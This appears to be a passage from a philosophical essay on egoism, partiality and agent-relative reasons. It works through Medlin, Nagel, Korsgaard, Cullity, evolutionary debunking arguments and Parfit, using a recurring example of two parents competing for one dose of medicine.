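Brian Medlin, an Australian philosopher, attacked egoism from another direction in *Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism* (1957). His target was *categorical* egoism, on which each person should put himself first whether or not others benefit. According to Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"* (2013), Medlin set aside *hypothetical* egoism, on which people should look after themselves because everyone will then be better off. Hauptli calls this view "closet utilitarianism", and it resembles the neutralist's defence of family life.

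One can put Medlin's argument in terms of the two parents:

1. To accept a principle is, among other things, to want people to succeed in acting on it.
2. Anyone who accepts that all parents should put their own children first accepts that Maria should put Leo first and that David should put Nina first.
3. So this person wants Maria to get the dose for Leo, whatever happens to Nina, and also wants David to get it for Nina, whatever happens to Leo.
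4. Nobody can have both, so accepting the principle involves incompatible wants.

The mistake is in step 1. Jesse Kalin, a defender of egoism, observed that a chess player may see that her opponent ought to move his bishop and check her king, without wanting him to do it. A judge can likewise believe that each barrister ought to do the best she can for her own client. He doesn't want both sides to win, and he may not care which does. Medlin's principle seems plausible because we often want people to do what they ought to do, but even then we may want them to try without wanting them to succeed. Maria can respect David for setting out to the pharmacy and still hope that he misses the bus.

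Medlin's first step looks more plausible if moral principles express attitudes, as Stevenson thought. Medlin himself held that ultimate ethical principles are arbitrary and can't be proved. James Dreier, in *Accepting Agent Centred Norms* (1996), treats the difficulty as a problem for *non-cognitivists*, who think that accepting a moral principle means having an attitude rather than a belief. If the attitude were a desire that everyone succeed, no one could coherently accept the principle about parents. Non-cognitivists can avoid this result by choosing a different attitude, such as a self-referring one that Maria would express as "let me look after my child" and would be ready to extend to any parent whose place she imagined taking. A realist doesn't have this problem, because she thinks that accepting the principle means believing it is true.

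A version of Medlin's worry remains as a practical difficulty. An egoist would often do better to keep his principle to himself, since he gains nothing by teaching his competitors to be ruthless. Parents usually have less reason to keep quiet. On most days, Maria benefits if other parents look after their own children, and she might even teach Leo to do the same one day. She has a motive for silence only when the children are competing for something scarce. It would be strange if a principle became false whenever it was better not to mention it.

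Tilley (2023), in *On an Alleged Refutation of Ethical Egoism*, says philosophers have long agreed that the many attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to prove egoism inconsistent all failed. He isn't sure the philosophers are right. He thinks Richmond Campbell's 1972 attempt was the most challenging, and he finds none of the replies to it satisfying.

But there may be a better reason to reject egoism. In *The Decline of Egoism* (2022, listed in PhilArchive's *Citations of Neutral and relative value after Moore*), Robert Shaver argues that most of the arguments made against egoism soon after Sidgwick were poor, but that one, which he calls the "grounds objection", was plausible. It says that an act may be right because of some fact other than its benefit to the agent. If Maria sits up with Leo, for instance, the egoist explains why this is right by what she gains, when the explanation surely has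 something to do with Leo. This objection doesn't count against special obligations, because on Ross's view Maria's reason is that Leo is her son, which isn't a fact about her gain. A person can therefore reject egoism without moving towards neutralism.

### Nagel's practical solipsism

Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* contains the most ambitious argument that all reasons are neutral. It relies on the idea that each of us is only one person among others who are equally real. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, summarises the central thought, and the argument goes roughly like this:

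1. I can think about my situation from my own point of view, and also impersonally, as the situation of someone who happens to be me.
2. When I judge from my own point of view that I have reason to do something, I accept a justification for wanting it to happen.
3. If I really see myself as one person among others, I must be able to make the same judgement impersonally, and it must still justify wanting the thing to happen.
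4. If my reason were purely relative, this would be impossible, because an impersonal judgement that *that person* has a reason would not justify anyone else in wanting anything.
5. So if I act on purely relative reasons, I fail to see myself as one person among others. I am a *practical solipsist*, who acts as if only he were fully real.

Solipsism is the belief that nothing exists except oneself. Nagel claims that an egoist needn't believe this but has a corresponding attitude to reasons.

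Critics, beginning with Nicholas Sturgeon in a 1974 article, have resisted the demand that the impersonal judgement carry the same justification for wanting something. Maria can think of herself impersonally, as a woman in a certain town whose son is ill and who has special reason to help him. This is a true judgement about a real person, and it gives the reason she acts on. If she leaves out the thought that *she* is this woman, she also leaves out what connects the reason to her, so it is unsurprising that the judgement no longer guides what she wants. A solipsist would deny that other people have reasons like his own, but Maria thinks that David's reason to help Nina is as good as hers to help Leo, so it is hard to see how she is treating him as less than real.

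Nagel also gave a more familiar argument. Suppose that you are tormenting a stranger, and someone asks how you would like it if a stranger did that to you. You would dislike it and also resent it. According to Nagel, resentment involves the thought that your tormentor has a reason to stop, namely that you don't like it. To him you are just some person or other. So you must think that a person's pain gives others a reason, and if yours does, so does everyone else's.

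This seems right about pain, but the test gives a different result in other cases. A climber whose ambition is to reach the top of Kilimanjaro would probably resent a stranger who pushed her off the path, but not one who declined to carry her bags. Maria would have good reason to resent David if he poured the medicine away out of spite. She would have much less reason to resent him for giving it to Nina, because she would have done the same for Leo. So the same reactions that support a neutral reason to relieve pain also suggest that we don't expect other people to respond to *all* of our reasons.

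Even if Nagel's argument worked, it would not prove that all reasons are neutral. In a later postscript to the book, he wrote that it shows only that every relative reason has a corresponding neutral one. The relative reason might still "retain some independent force". Korsgaard adds that nothing in the original argument required relative reasons to derive from neutral ones.

This concession matters a great deal in the medicine case. Suppose, with invented figures, that each child's survival gives everyone a neutral reason of strength 10. If these are the only reasons, Maria and David should both be indifferent about which child gets the dose. But if Maria also keeps an independent reason of strength 3 to help Leo, and David keeps an equally strong one to help Nina, then Maria's reasons total 13 for Leo and 10 for Nina, while David's totals are reversed. The parents therefore have opposing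 aims, even though their neutral reasons are much stronger than their relative ones.

By *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel no longer thought that every relative reason had a neutral counterpart, and he allowed that the climber's desire might give other people no reason to help her. Korsgaard attributes the change largely to Bernard Williams's complaint that utilitarianism doesn't let people's own commitments guide what they do. Someone can find a project the most important thing in the world without thinking it is that important for everybody. Nagel still held that other people's pain gives us reasons, and his first argument may help explain why someone who felt no such reason would be missing something. But it doesn't support the stronger conclusion that knowing the moral truth would give everyone the same aims.

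### Reasons we can share

Korsgaard thinks Nagel and his critics overlooked a possibility, which she calls *Intersubjectivism*. On this view, values begin as the concerns of particular people and become common to us when we take each other seriously and come to share each other's ends. She contrasts it with *Objective Realism*, on which a person's happiness has value for everyone, whether or not anyone cares about it. Both views can make suffering a concern for everyone. For the Objective Realist it is bad in itself, while for the Intersubjectivist it is bad for everyone because it is bad for the sufferer.

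The two views differ on whether value can be added up across people. An Objective Realist can say that two happy people are better than one because there is more of something good. An Intersubjectivist will say that my happiness is good for me and yours is good for you, but that the sum isn't good for anyone and so isn't a value. This blocks the usual argument for consequentialism, but it also makes some cases harder to explain. If the single dose could save the whole village, the obvious reason to hand it over is that many lives are at stake. Korsgaard would need a different explanation, perhaps based on what Maria could say to each villager if she refused.

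Intersubjectivism is also less helpful to neutralists than it seems. Korsgaard says that if values come from human relations, we have no reason to suppose that everyone must share all of them. Some claims may come from our common humanity, and others from friendships, marriages and local communities. So Maria and Leo may share reasons that David doesn't.

Korsgaard makes a better case against the idea that personal reasons are purely private. In one of her examples, someone wants to write an important book on Kant. Her ambition is more than an urge, because she thinks such a book would be worth having and also wants to be the one who writes it. Other people can understand why the book is worth writing, and some may want it written, even if they don't care who writes it. Similarly, the climber can explain what is splendid about the mountain.

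In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard went further and argued that reasons are inherently public, drawing on Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a private language. In *Korsgaard's Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, De Maagt (2018) reports that this argument has been heavily criticised and agrees with the critics, though he finds a different argument for concern for others in her work. One problem is that "public" can mean two things. It can mean that I can communicate a reason to you, so that you understand why it counts in favour of my action, or that the reason also counts in favour of *your* helping me. A private language would be one that nobody else could understand, so the analogy supports only the claim that reasons must be communicable.

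David fully understands Maria's reason and has one just like it, but it doesn't follow that he should help her get the dose. Understanding her reason may give him other duties, such as not deceiving her about when the pharmacy opens and listening if she proposes drawing lots. These duties concern how he may pursue his own aim, and he could fulfill all of them without adopting hers.

Korsgaard could accept most of this, since she denies that morality is fundamentally about bringing something about. She thinks it is fundamentally about people doing things together. In the medicine case, the parents could look for a way to allocate the dose that both can accept. They would then agree on a decision, as they would if they drew lots, but still prefer different results. Her view is an attractive account of what partial people owe each other, but it doesn't give them the same aims. Realists would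 also have to change it before they could adopt it, because on her account values would not exist in a world without rational agents.

### Good relative to whom?

Some philosophers who accept relative reasons also claim that value is relative. Cullity (2015), in *Neutral and Relative Value*, gives an example. My daughter and your son apply for the same job, and my daughter gets it. It makes sense for me to call this good and for you to call it bad, and we should reject the question of which of us is correct. Similarly, one card player may say that the draw pile is on the left while the player opposite says it is on the right.

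One might object that we are judging different things, since I am pleased about my daughter's success and you are sorry about your son's failure. Cullity therefore changes the case so that our children apply for different jobs and both succeed. Each of us can see that two good things have happened, but it would be odd for me to celebrate your son's success as much as my daughter's. On Cullity's view, her success is more valuable relative to me. This is a fact about what response is fitting, not about how I feel, so her success would still be worth my celebrating even if I were depressed and unmoved by the news.

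In the early 1980s, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used relative value to widen consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its outcome is. He suggested that people could properly evaluate the same outcome differently, depending on their part in it. In *Positional Objectivity* (1993), he compared this to observation. The sun and the moon look about the same size from the earth. This is true only from a certain position, but it isn't a matter of opinion, since anyone here would see the same. Similarly, someone might hold that Leo's recovery is best from Maria's position and that David would agree if he were in her position.

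The comparison shows that something can be relative and objective at once, as agent-relative reasons are. But it is imperfect, because we can correct for position when we want to know how big the sun really is, and nobody thinks its apparent size is a rival to its real size. If value works the same way, Maria's view of Leo's recovery is only how things look from where she stands, and a neutralist will ask her to correct for that. Sen needs something about Maria's position to make her response appropriate even after she has taken its partiality into account.

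Donald Regan, an American philosopher and lawyer, replied to Sen in 1983, defending something close to Moore's conception. He thought goodness is central to morality because it gives moral agents a common object to work for, and that it can't do this if what is good depends on who is judging. This fairly describes what is at stake, but it doesn't show that moral agents have a common object, which is the point neutralists and their opponents dispute.

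Relative value seemed to offer consequentialists a particular advantage. Cullity expresses the appeal of their theory in the principle that if you know one of your possible acts will produce the best result, all things considered, you may do it. This is hard to deny. But imagine that I am about to torture one person to stop two others from being tortured, and that you could prevent me. Most people who believe in constraints think that I shouldn't do it, and also that you shouldn't step in, since more people would then be tortured. A single ranking of outcomes can't support both judgements. If it is better that I don't torture, you should stop me, and if it is better that the two escape, I should go ahead. Both judgements can stand if the outcome in which I don't torture ranks higher relative to me and the other ranks higher relative to you. Not everyone will agree about the bystander, but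 without this or a similar judgement the example doesn't show that the ranking has to be relative.

*Not So Promising After All* (Schroeder 2006) identifies a problem for theories on which the goodness of an outcome varies with the evaluator. Douglas Portmore had proposed such a theory, hoping to preserve the idea that one may always bring about the best outcome available. Suppose that when Maria says "best", she means best relative to *her*. Then her claim that anyone may bring about the best outcome implies that David may always do what is best relative to Maria, even if this means neglecting Nina. Anyone who believes in special obligations should reject that. To avoid the problem, the theory has to rank outcomes relative to the person who acts, not the person who speaks, just as a realist has to treat reasons as relative to the person who acts.

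Schroeder (2007) raises a more basic doubt in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*, where he questions whether the phrase "good relative to" has a clear sense. The principle that one may always do what is best is attractive because we understand the ordinary word "best". If a philosopher replaces "best" with a new technical phrase, we need a reason to believe the new principle is as attractive.

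Cullity notes that the ordinary phrase "good for" can mean that something benefits a person, that it serves her purposes, or that she thinks it good. None of these is what Sen needs. Fletcher, in *The Locative Analysis of Good For Formulated and Defended*, likewise separates what is good for someone, meaning what adds to her well-being, from what she has reason to favour. If Maria caught a fatal infection while fetching the dose for Leo, his recovery could still be the outcome she had most reason to want, but the trip would have been very bad for her.

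Cullity explains relative value by what it is fitting to favour. Whether a response is fitting can depend on who is responding. If only you enjoy oysters, a plate of them may be worth wanting for you but not for me. Similarly, an outcome is good relative to Maria if it is fitting for *her* to favour it. This restores the possibility that Moore dismissed when he claimed that what is fitting must simply be good in itself. It also gives "good relative to" a clear sense, and I think it meets Schroeder's demand for an explanation. However, it makes relative value look more like another way of describing what people have reason to want than a discovery about outcomes.

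### What neutral value would then be

If goodness is always goodness relative to somebody, we also need to know what it means to call an outcome good without qualification. One suggestion is that it is good relative to everyone. Cullity objects that no outcome could then be worse without qualification but better relative to me, and partiality and constraints require that this be possible. Another suggestion is that the outcome is good relative to what Sidgwick called "the point of view of the Universe". But the universe doesn't favour anything, so nothing can be a fitting object of its favour.

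According to Cullity, Smith's 2003 paper offers a better account. Something is neutrally good if we can describe what makes it worth favouring without mentioning the person who should favour it. The rescue of a child is neutrally good, and the rescue of *my* child is also relatively good. Both kinds of goodness count for Maria, and the relative goodness may outweigh the neutral.

Cullity objects with the example of a race between two equally deserving runners. Each should want to win, but a tie might be the best outcome impartially. He argues that Smith's account can't allow this, because the tie isn't best relative to anybody. Smith might reply that each runner has some reason to welcome a tie but more reason to want to win. The objection succeeds only if a competitor shouldn't welcome the tie at all.

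Cullity prefers to say that an outcome is neutrally good if it would be fitting for an impartial spectator to favour it, provided she is impartial in the right way. A judge who decides a lawsuit by tossing a coin is impartial, but not in a way that makes his verdicts good. Whether the spectator should attend to need, desert or agreed procedures depends on the case.

This account fits the two groups that wanted to divide 100 units. With logarithmic value, a spectator who gave the groups equal weight would choose an even split, although at *w* = 0.5 each group has most reason to want 66.7 units for itself. With linear value, every division produces the same total, so the spectator would need some further idea of fairness to prefer the even split. So people may agree about which outcome is impartially best, and even about why, although none of them has most reason to pursue it.

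### Do special reasons need a special kind of value?

If Schroeder's doubts were correct, it might seem that we would have to give up agent-relative reasons too. In *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, Thomas (1997) asks whether two people could agree about all the values in a situation and still reach different conclusions about what they ought to do. He says our first response must be that they can't, because a person's reasons can't be detached from the values they see in the situation. If values determine reasons and Maria and David see the same values, they should reach the same conclusion.

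But even if values help to determine reasons, other facts may help too. Suppose that Leo and Nina are equally valuable, that their recoveries would be equally good, and that there is no such thing as goodness relative to a parent. Being someone's parent could still affect how one has reason to respond to the child's value. Keller and Löschke both combine neutral values with relative reasons in something like this way, and Ross didn't think the reason had to come from the value of an outcome.

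The neutralist could answer that all reasons depend on the value of outcomes. *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* argues that if considerations of value ground all reasons for action, there are no agent-relative restrictions. Many philosophers would disagree, and Sen and Portmore have tried to combine such restrictions with a value-based theory. But if the paper is right, we can't accept both, and someone who is more confident that she shouldn't torture one person to prevent two tortures than that all reasons come from value should give up the claim about value.

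The structure of reasons doesn't favour the neutralist either. Schroeder (2007), in *Reasons and agent-neutrality*, compares "this is a reason *for Maria* to act" with "this is a reason to act". Some philosophers explain the first in terms of the second, as if reasons existed in general and a person's own reasons were just the ones she was in a position to act on. Schroeder thinks it is more obvious to explain the second in terms of the first. On this approach, a reason that isn't tied to a particular person can be treated as a reason for everyone, and whether a given reason is a reason for everyone is a further question. Moore, and perhaps Nagel in 1970, made the mistake of starting from reasons or values that belong to nobody in particular and then finding no way for them to become anyone's own.

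Agent-relative reasons don't depend on agent-relative value. A realist can say that Leo's recovery and Nina's recovery would be equally good, that Maria has special reason to help Leo, and that David has special reason to help Nina. The realist can add that Leo's recovery is good relative to Maria. This either means only that it is fitting for Maria to favour his recovery, which describes the same reason in different words, or makes a further claim that the realist doesn't need.

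## Does the evolutionary origin of partiality discredit it?

Even if an objective morality could contain partial reasons, there may not be any. Maria's main evidence for them is that it seems obvious to her that she has special reason to help Leo, and nearly all parents feel the same about their own children. If natural selection would have made this seem obvious whether or not it was true, her evidence may be very weak.

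This is a *debunking argument*, an argument that a belief lacks support because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. It can't show that the belief is false. A student who picks an exam answer by tossing a coin has no reason to trust the answer, but it may still be right.

### Why selection favours kin

In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene that makes an animal help its relatives will tend to spread. It will do so if

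*rB* > *C*,

where *C* is the cost to the helper and *B* is the benefit to the relative, both measured in reproductive success. The remaining term, *r*, is their relatedness, which is roughly the chance that the relative has inherited a copy of the same gene. It is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins.

Someone once asked the biologist J. B. S. Haldane whether he would die for his brother. He said no, but he would for two brothers or eight cousins. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) point out in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* that these numbers are only the break-even point. If Haldane died to save two brothers, *rB* would be ½ × 2 = 1, which is what his own life was worth in these terms. Selection would favour the sacrifice only if he saved at least three brothers (*rB* = 1.5) or nine cousins (*rB* = 1.125). For strangers, *r* is close to zero, so hardly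 any number would be enough.

Mackie (1978) applied this way of thinking to moral attitudes in *The Law of the Jungle*. Following Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, he argued that selection tends strongly to produce selfish behaviour, because an animal's genes are more certain to be in its own body than in any other. But selection also produces behaviour that fits Broad's self-referential altruism, such as special care for one's own children and perhaps one's siblings.

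Natural selection can also produce something like loyalty to friends. Mackie takes from Dawkins the example of birds that can't peck the ticks off their own heads. "Suckers" groom any bird that needs it, "cheats" groom nobody, and "grudgers" groom strangers but refuse any bird that has failed to return the favour. If there are only suckers and cheats, the cheats save time and energy and the suckers die out. But if there are enough grudgers to begin with, the cheats run out of suckers to exploit, and the grudgers take over.

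In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that natural selection helps to explain why we judge that we have greater obligations to our own children than to complete strangers. A creature that saw kinship as a reason to harm someone would attack its own offspring and leave no descendants. Street thinks people inherit tendencies more basic than moral judgements, like whatever pulls a bird towards feeding its chicks, and that people who have language can turn these tendencies into judgements and question them. She admits that the details are speculative but thinks the outline is secure enough to be worth pursuing.

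### Debunking only the partial reasons

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use evolution to resolve Sidgwick's dualism in favour of impartiality. Their argument, which Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, summarises, goes roughly like this:

1. If selection would have given us a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that the belief seems obvious does not justify it.
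2. Selection would have led us to believe that we have special reason to help ourselves and our kin, whether or not we do.
3. Selection would not have led us to believe in *universal benevolence*, the principle that everyone's good matters equally, because acting on it would have reduced our ancestors' reproductive success.
4. Nothing else that is unrelated to truth explains why thoughtful people accept universal benevolence, so they have probably grasped its truth by reason.
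5. So we should keep our belief in universal benevolence and give up our belief in partial reasons.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer offer an explanation of why selection left us able to grasp a principle that does our genes no good. They argue that the ability to reason came "as a package". Our ancestors needed it to solve problems that threatened their survival, but it also lets us do advanced mathematics and, they think, grasp moral truths. In their view, selection could not easily have removed the useless parts and kept the rest.

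Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, objects that selection would produce neither egoism nor universal benevolence, but concern for kin with some bias towards oneself. He concludes that egoism is at least as hard to debunk as universal benevolence. Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede that egoism is not exactly what selection would favour, but reply that serving one's own interests usually helps one's genes, while sacrificing for strangers usually doesn't. This dispute matters to egoists but doesn't help Maria, because her belief that she has special reason to help her son is very close to what Hamilton's rule would lead us to expect. The debunking argument therefore works against her if it works against anyone.

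Brad Hooker looked for a common-sense principle about relatives that selection would not explain. His example was that we should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small benefit to a young, fertile one. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that universal benevolence already implies this, because the old relative would benefit more. If Hooker would also favour the old relative over a stranger who would benefit even more, his principle is partial. But Singer and de Lazari-Radek then suggest that people hold it because parents and elders, who gain from being favoured, taught them their morality.

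This explanation is plausible, but if we can so easily explain a belief without supposing that it is true, we can probably do the same for the belief in universal benevolence. Darwin thought that sympathy for all sentient beings arose incidentally, as our sympathies became more tender and spread more widely. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that benevolence is open to debunking too, and an Oxford thesis by Cofnas (2020) includes a chapter on how belief in universal benevolence could have arisen without being true.

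Hauskeller makes a more basic objection to step 4. If universal benevolence is a by-product of an ability that evolved for other purposes, we can explain why people believe in it without assuming that it is true. The idea of a package explains how we *could* have become able to grasp moral truths, but it doesn't show that we did. This seems right, and it makes step 4 the weakest in the argument. Selection may fail to favour a belief simply because it is a useless mistake. Singer and de Lazari-Radek themselves call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

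### What happens to pain

Suppose step 4 is right and belief in universal benevolence survives. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, argues that this would help neutralists very little. Universal benevolence tells us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't tell us what anyone's good consists in. Utilitarians would add that pleasure is good and pain is bad. But hardly any belief is easier to explain by natural selection than the belief that pain is bad, because animals that don't mind being injured leave fewer descendants.

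Kahane concludes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer face a dilemma. If their argument discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. They would still have the principle that if anything is good for people, we should promote it impartially, but they would have no reason to think that suffering less is good for anyone. If they can find a way to defend the belief that suffering is bad, the same defence will probably work for partiality.

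De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if evolution undermines every theory of well-being equally, it gives us no reason to prefer one theory to another, so the debate between them stays where it was. Kahane compares this debate to one among cult members who disagree about why their leader is great. If they discover that they all believe in him because he brainwashed them, they should conclude that they have no reason to think he is great at all, rather than resume their old argument.

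Kahane adds that natural selection may not easily explain why people believe some theories of well-being, such as the theory that the best life consists of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. A neutralist who wanted to remove evolutionary influence from ethics might have to take these theories more seriously than the theory that pain is bad. He doubts that de Lazari-Radek and Singer would be willing to do this, but their only good ground for refusing would be an intuition of the kind they distrust.

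The most promising way to separate pain from partiality is to say that anyone in pain can feel that it is bad. Kahane distinguishes feeling what a pain is like, which is consistent with the evolutionary explanation, from perceiving that the pain is *bad*. Neutralists face a further problem. Someone in pain feels at most that *she* has reason to want it to stop. It isn't clear how she could learn from this feeling that everyone else has the same reason, as universal benevolence requires.

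### Street's dilemma for realists

De Lazari-Radek and Singer were responding to Street, who thinks evolution causes trouble for realism about *all* value. Since natural selection has greatly influenced what we value, she asks how this influence relates to the independent truths that realists believe in.

A realist may say that selection pushed our judgements in directions unrelated to the truths about value. But then we would be very lucky if many of those judgements were correct. Or the realist may say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp these truths. Street thinks this is bad science. We can explain why parents who cared for their children left more descendants without supposing that they were right to care for them.

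Street thinks it's implausible that we know nothing about value, so she thinks we should give up realism instead. If truths about reasons depend on our attitudes, it isn't surprising that creatures with our evolved attitudes often get them right.

Realists have replied by explaining why evolved beliefs could match independent truths even if selection did not favor beliefs for being true. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, considers the belief that pain is bad. If pain is bad, selection led us to a true belief by making us avoid injury. If pain isn't bad, we are badly mistaken about value, but we would be mistaken whatever evolution had done. The argument gives realists who already believe that pain is bad a reason not to be surprised that evolved creatures believe it too, though it doesn't prove the belief true.

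Someone may object that the realist can't assume that pain is bad when her judgement about pain is what is in question. Parfit replied with the example of a despot who asks us to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. We couldn't, but that wouldn't show that the clock is wrong.

In *Knowing What Matters*, Chappell (2012) accepts the clock example but thinks Parfit conceded too much by also saying that an evolutionary origin for most of our beliefs about value would count strongly against them. Chappell argues that every belief has some natural cause, and the cause alone is no reason to give up the belief. If we met a kind and cooperative alien species, we would judge its members roughly right about morality however they got that way, and we may judge ourselves by the same standard.

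Street compares this kind of realist to someone who insists that she has won the lottery when her only evidence is that she bought a ticket. Chappell answers that we give each ticket the same chance because a random process picks the winner. No such process determines the moral truth, so we needn't think that "pain is good" is as likely to be true as "pain is bad".

This defends the realist's right to keep her beliefs, but it will not persuade anyone who doesn't share them. Aliens who thought pain was good could reason the same way. Chappell accepts this and says they would be mistaken about pain.

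### Would partial reasons still have to go?

A realist who answers Street in one of these ways seems able to give the same answer about partiality. Suppose that parents have special reason to care for their own children. The relationship that gives them this reason also explains why selection made parents care, since children carry their parents' genes. Selection would then have led parents towards a true belief, although the belief did not spread because it was true. Kahane makes the general point that believers in partiality can also use any defence that begins from our strongest convictions, if they feel as strongly about partiality.

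A neutralist can object that hardly anyone disputes that pain is bad, whereas neutralists do dispute that partial reasons exist. The objection is fair, but neutralists are probably in the minority. Sidgwick thought it was certainly not self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to strangers whose happiness depends equally on us. Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree with Sidgwick.

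Singer and de Lazari-Radek also discuss Parfit's case in which you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live slightly longer. Parfit thinks your weak moral reason to save the stranger doesn't outweigh your strong reason to save yourself. They reply that the moral reason seems weak only from your own standpoint, and that from an impartial standpoint the stranger has more to lose. Their main argument for judging the case impartially is that the partial standpoint's evolutionary origin discredits it. If Kahane is right, they can't rely on that argument.

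It may still be reasonable to give up some partial beliefs. Selection may have made people suspicious of strangers, for example, and few realists would defend this suspicion on the ground that it seems natural. But we reject hostility to strangers because we can't find anything about them that would justify it, and its evolutionary origin only gives us an extra reason to look for a justification. Rach Cosker-Rowland's *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2019) names Kahane among several philosophers who doubt that evolutionary arguments can debunk only some of our moral beliefs.

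The evolutionary explanation may be more damaging to beliefs about *how much* partiality is justified. Even if parents have special reason to help their children, selection did not tend to give them an accurate idea of how strong that reason is. A parent who counted other children's interests at nine tenths of her own child's would probably have left fewer descendants than one who counted them at one tenth. So if Maria feels that Nina's interests count for a tenth as much as Leo's, she has some reason to suspect that the true figure is higher. Milder partiality may make conflicts less serious, as it did for the two groups with 100 units.

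### Does personal identity matter less than we think?

Parfit also had an argument against self-interest that doesn't depend on evolution. Many egoists think it is irrational to care less about a pain just because it will come later, since *when* a pain occurs does not affect how bad it is. Parfit suggested that we could say the same about *who* will feel it. He came to think this comparison has some force but is not decisive.

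In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit questioned whether the boundary between oneself and other people is as deep as egoists assume. Most of us think that any future person must either be me or not be me, and that this is a further fact beyond any facts about bodies and minds. Parfit thought there was no such further fact. In his view, I am the same person over time because my experiences, memories, intentions and character are linked in the right way, and these links can be stronger or weaker.

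Parfit asks us to imagine that surgeons transplant each half of someone's brain into a different body, and that both of the resulting people wake up with her memories and character. She can't be both of them, because they are two different people. But her relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, so it would be a mistake to think the operation is as bad as death. Parfit concluded that these psychological links matter and identity itself doesn't. He wrote that his life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that when he changed his view, the walls disappeared and he felt closer to other people.

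Parfit's account of identity weakens one reason for special concern about oneself, the thought that a deep metaphysical fact separates my future from everyone else's. It also suggests that such concern might reasonably vary in strength. A young smoker who has little in common with the old man he will become might care less about that man's lungs, though others could then object that he is harming someone rather like another person. The account makes egoism less natural but doesn't refute it, because, as Crisp points out, an egoist can accept it and still say that each of us should make his own life, understood as a series of experiences, go as well as possible.

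Crisp is now more sympathetic to a radical, Buddhist view on which there are moments of consciousness but no lasting selves. Egoism is hard even to state on that view. But Crisp adds that we would probably have to give up talk of actions and reasons too, and could then say only that the world would be better if it contained more well-being. If so, the view doesn't support the claim that moral truth gives everyone the same aims, because it wouldn't give anyone reasons to act.

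The argument has much less effect on partiality to other people. Maria never thought that she and Leo were the same person, so she has no such belief to give up. If her reason comes from their relationship, it rests on things like shared memories, daily care and plans for his future, which resemble the links that Parfit thinks matter within a single life. Someone who cares about such links may even find it natural to care specially about the people with whom she shares them. Links between people can also weaken, so Parfit's view might suggest that Maria would have less special reason to help Leo if they had been strangers for forty years, but many believers in special obligations would already say that. Showing that Leo and Nina have equal claims on Maria would require an argument that her relationship with Leo doesn't matter, and Parfit's account of identity doesn't provide one.

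### Agents shaped by later selection

Evolution is still happening, and not only to genes. Mackie notes that selection can act on anything that copies itself with occasional errors, if the copies' survival isn't guaranteed. Following Dawkins, he adds that tunes, fashions and beliefs can evolve too, often much faster than genes, and can spread without benefiting the people who adopt them.

The following is an inference from Mackie's general account, not a claim he makes. Suppose that future agents, whatever they are like, come from a long process in which groups that favoured their own members grew and passed on their attitudes more successfully than groups that didn't. Almost all of these agents might sincerely believe that they have special reason to favour their own kind. But they would probably believe this whether or not it was true, so their agreement would be weak evidence for it.

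Agreement produced by selection is only weak evidence that there are agent-relative reasons, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone starts out 50 per cent confident that there are such reasons. She thinks selection had a 95 per cent chance of producing agreement on them if they exist, and a 90 per cent chance if they don't. Finding that everyone agrees should raise her confidence only to about 51 per cent. If the agents had instead thought the question through independently, and she put the chance of agreement at 95 per cent if the reasons exist but 30 per cent if they don't, the same finding should raise her confidence to about 76 per cent.

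If selection instead favoured groups whose members treated everyone impartially, perhaps because partial groups kept destroying themselves, widespread belief in universal benevolence would be equally weak evidence. Mackie thought such selection between groups is possible but exceptional, because it requires something like geographical isolation to keep the groups apart.

Later agents could answer, as Chappell does, that their history helped them see the truth about partiality, and they might be right. But an outsider would have to examine their reasons rather than just count how many of them agreed. The groups would also have opposing aims whether or not their shared belief was true, since agents who believe they have special reason to favour their own kind will usually act on that belief.

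## Is a morality mistaken if its aims are worse achieved when everyone follows it?

Even if the evolutionary argument fails and parents do have special reason to favour their own children, parents who all act on this reason may do less for their own children than parents who all ignore it. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, Parfit (1979) asked what it would show about our morality if acting on it made us achieve our moral aims less well. In the first part of *Reasons and Persons*, he argues that this does happen, and that common-sense morality is therefore mistaken and needs revision. Moore's attack on partiality relied on a theory of goodness, and Medlin's on a theory of what it is to accept a principle, whereas Parfit starts from the aims that partial parents already have.

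### Two parents and two afternoons

In an invented example, Maria and David each have a free afternoon to teach one child. Maria is good at mathematics, which David's child, Nina, finds hard. David is good at French, which Maria's child, Leo, finds hard. So each parent can give 2 units of benefit to their own child or 3 units to the other's. They can't communicate, so each has to choose without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much benefit Leo gets.

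| | David teaches Leo | David teaches Nina |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maria teaches Leo | 5 | 2 |
| Maria teaches Nina | 3 | 0 |

If David teaches Leo, Leo gets 5 units if Maria teaches him too and 3 if she doesn't. If David teaches Nina, Leo gets 2 units if Maria teaches him and 0 if she doesn't. So whatever David does, Leo is 2 units better off if Maria teaches him. David can reason in the same way about Nina. If each parent cares only about their own child, both will teach their own, and each child will get 2 units. If they taught each other's children instead, each child would get 3.

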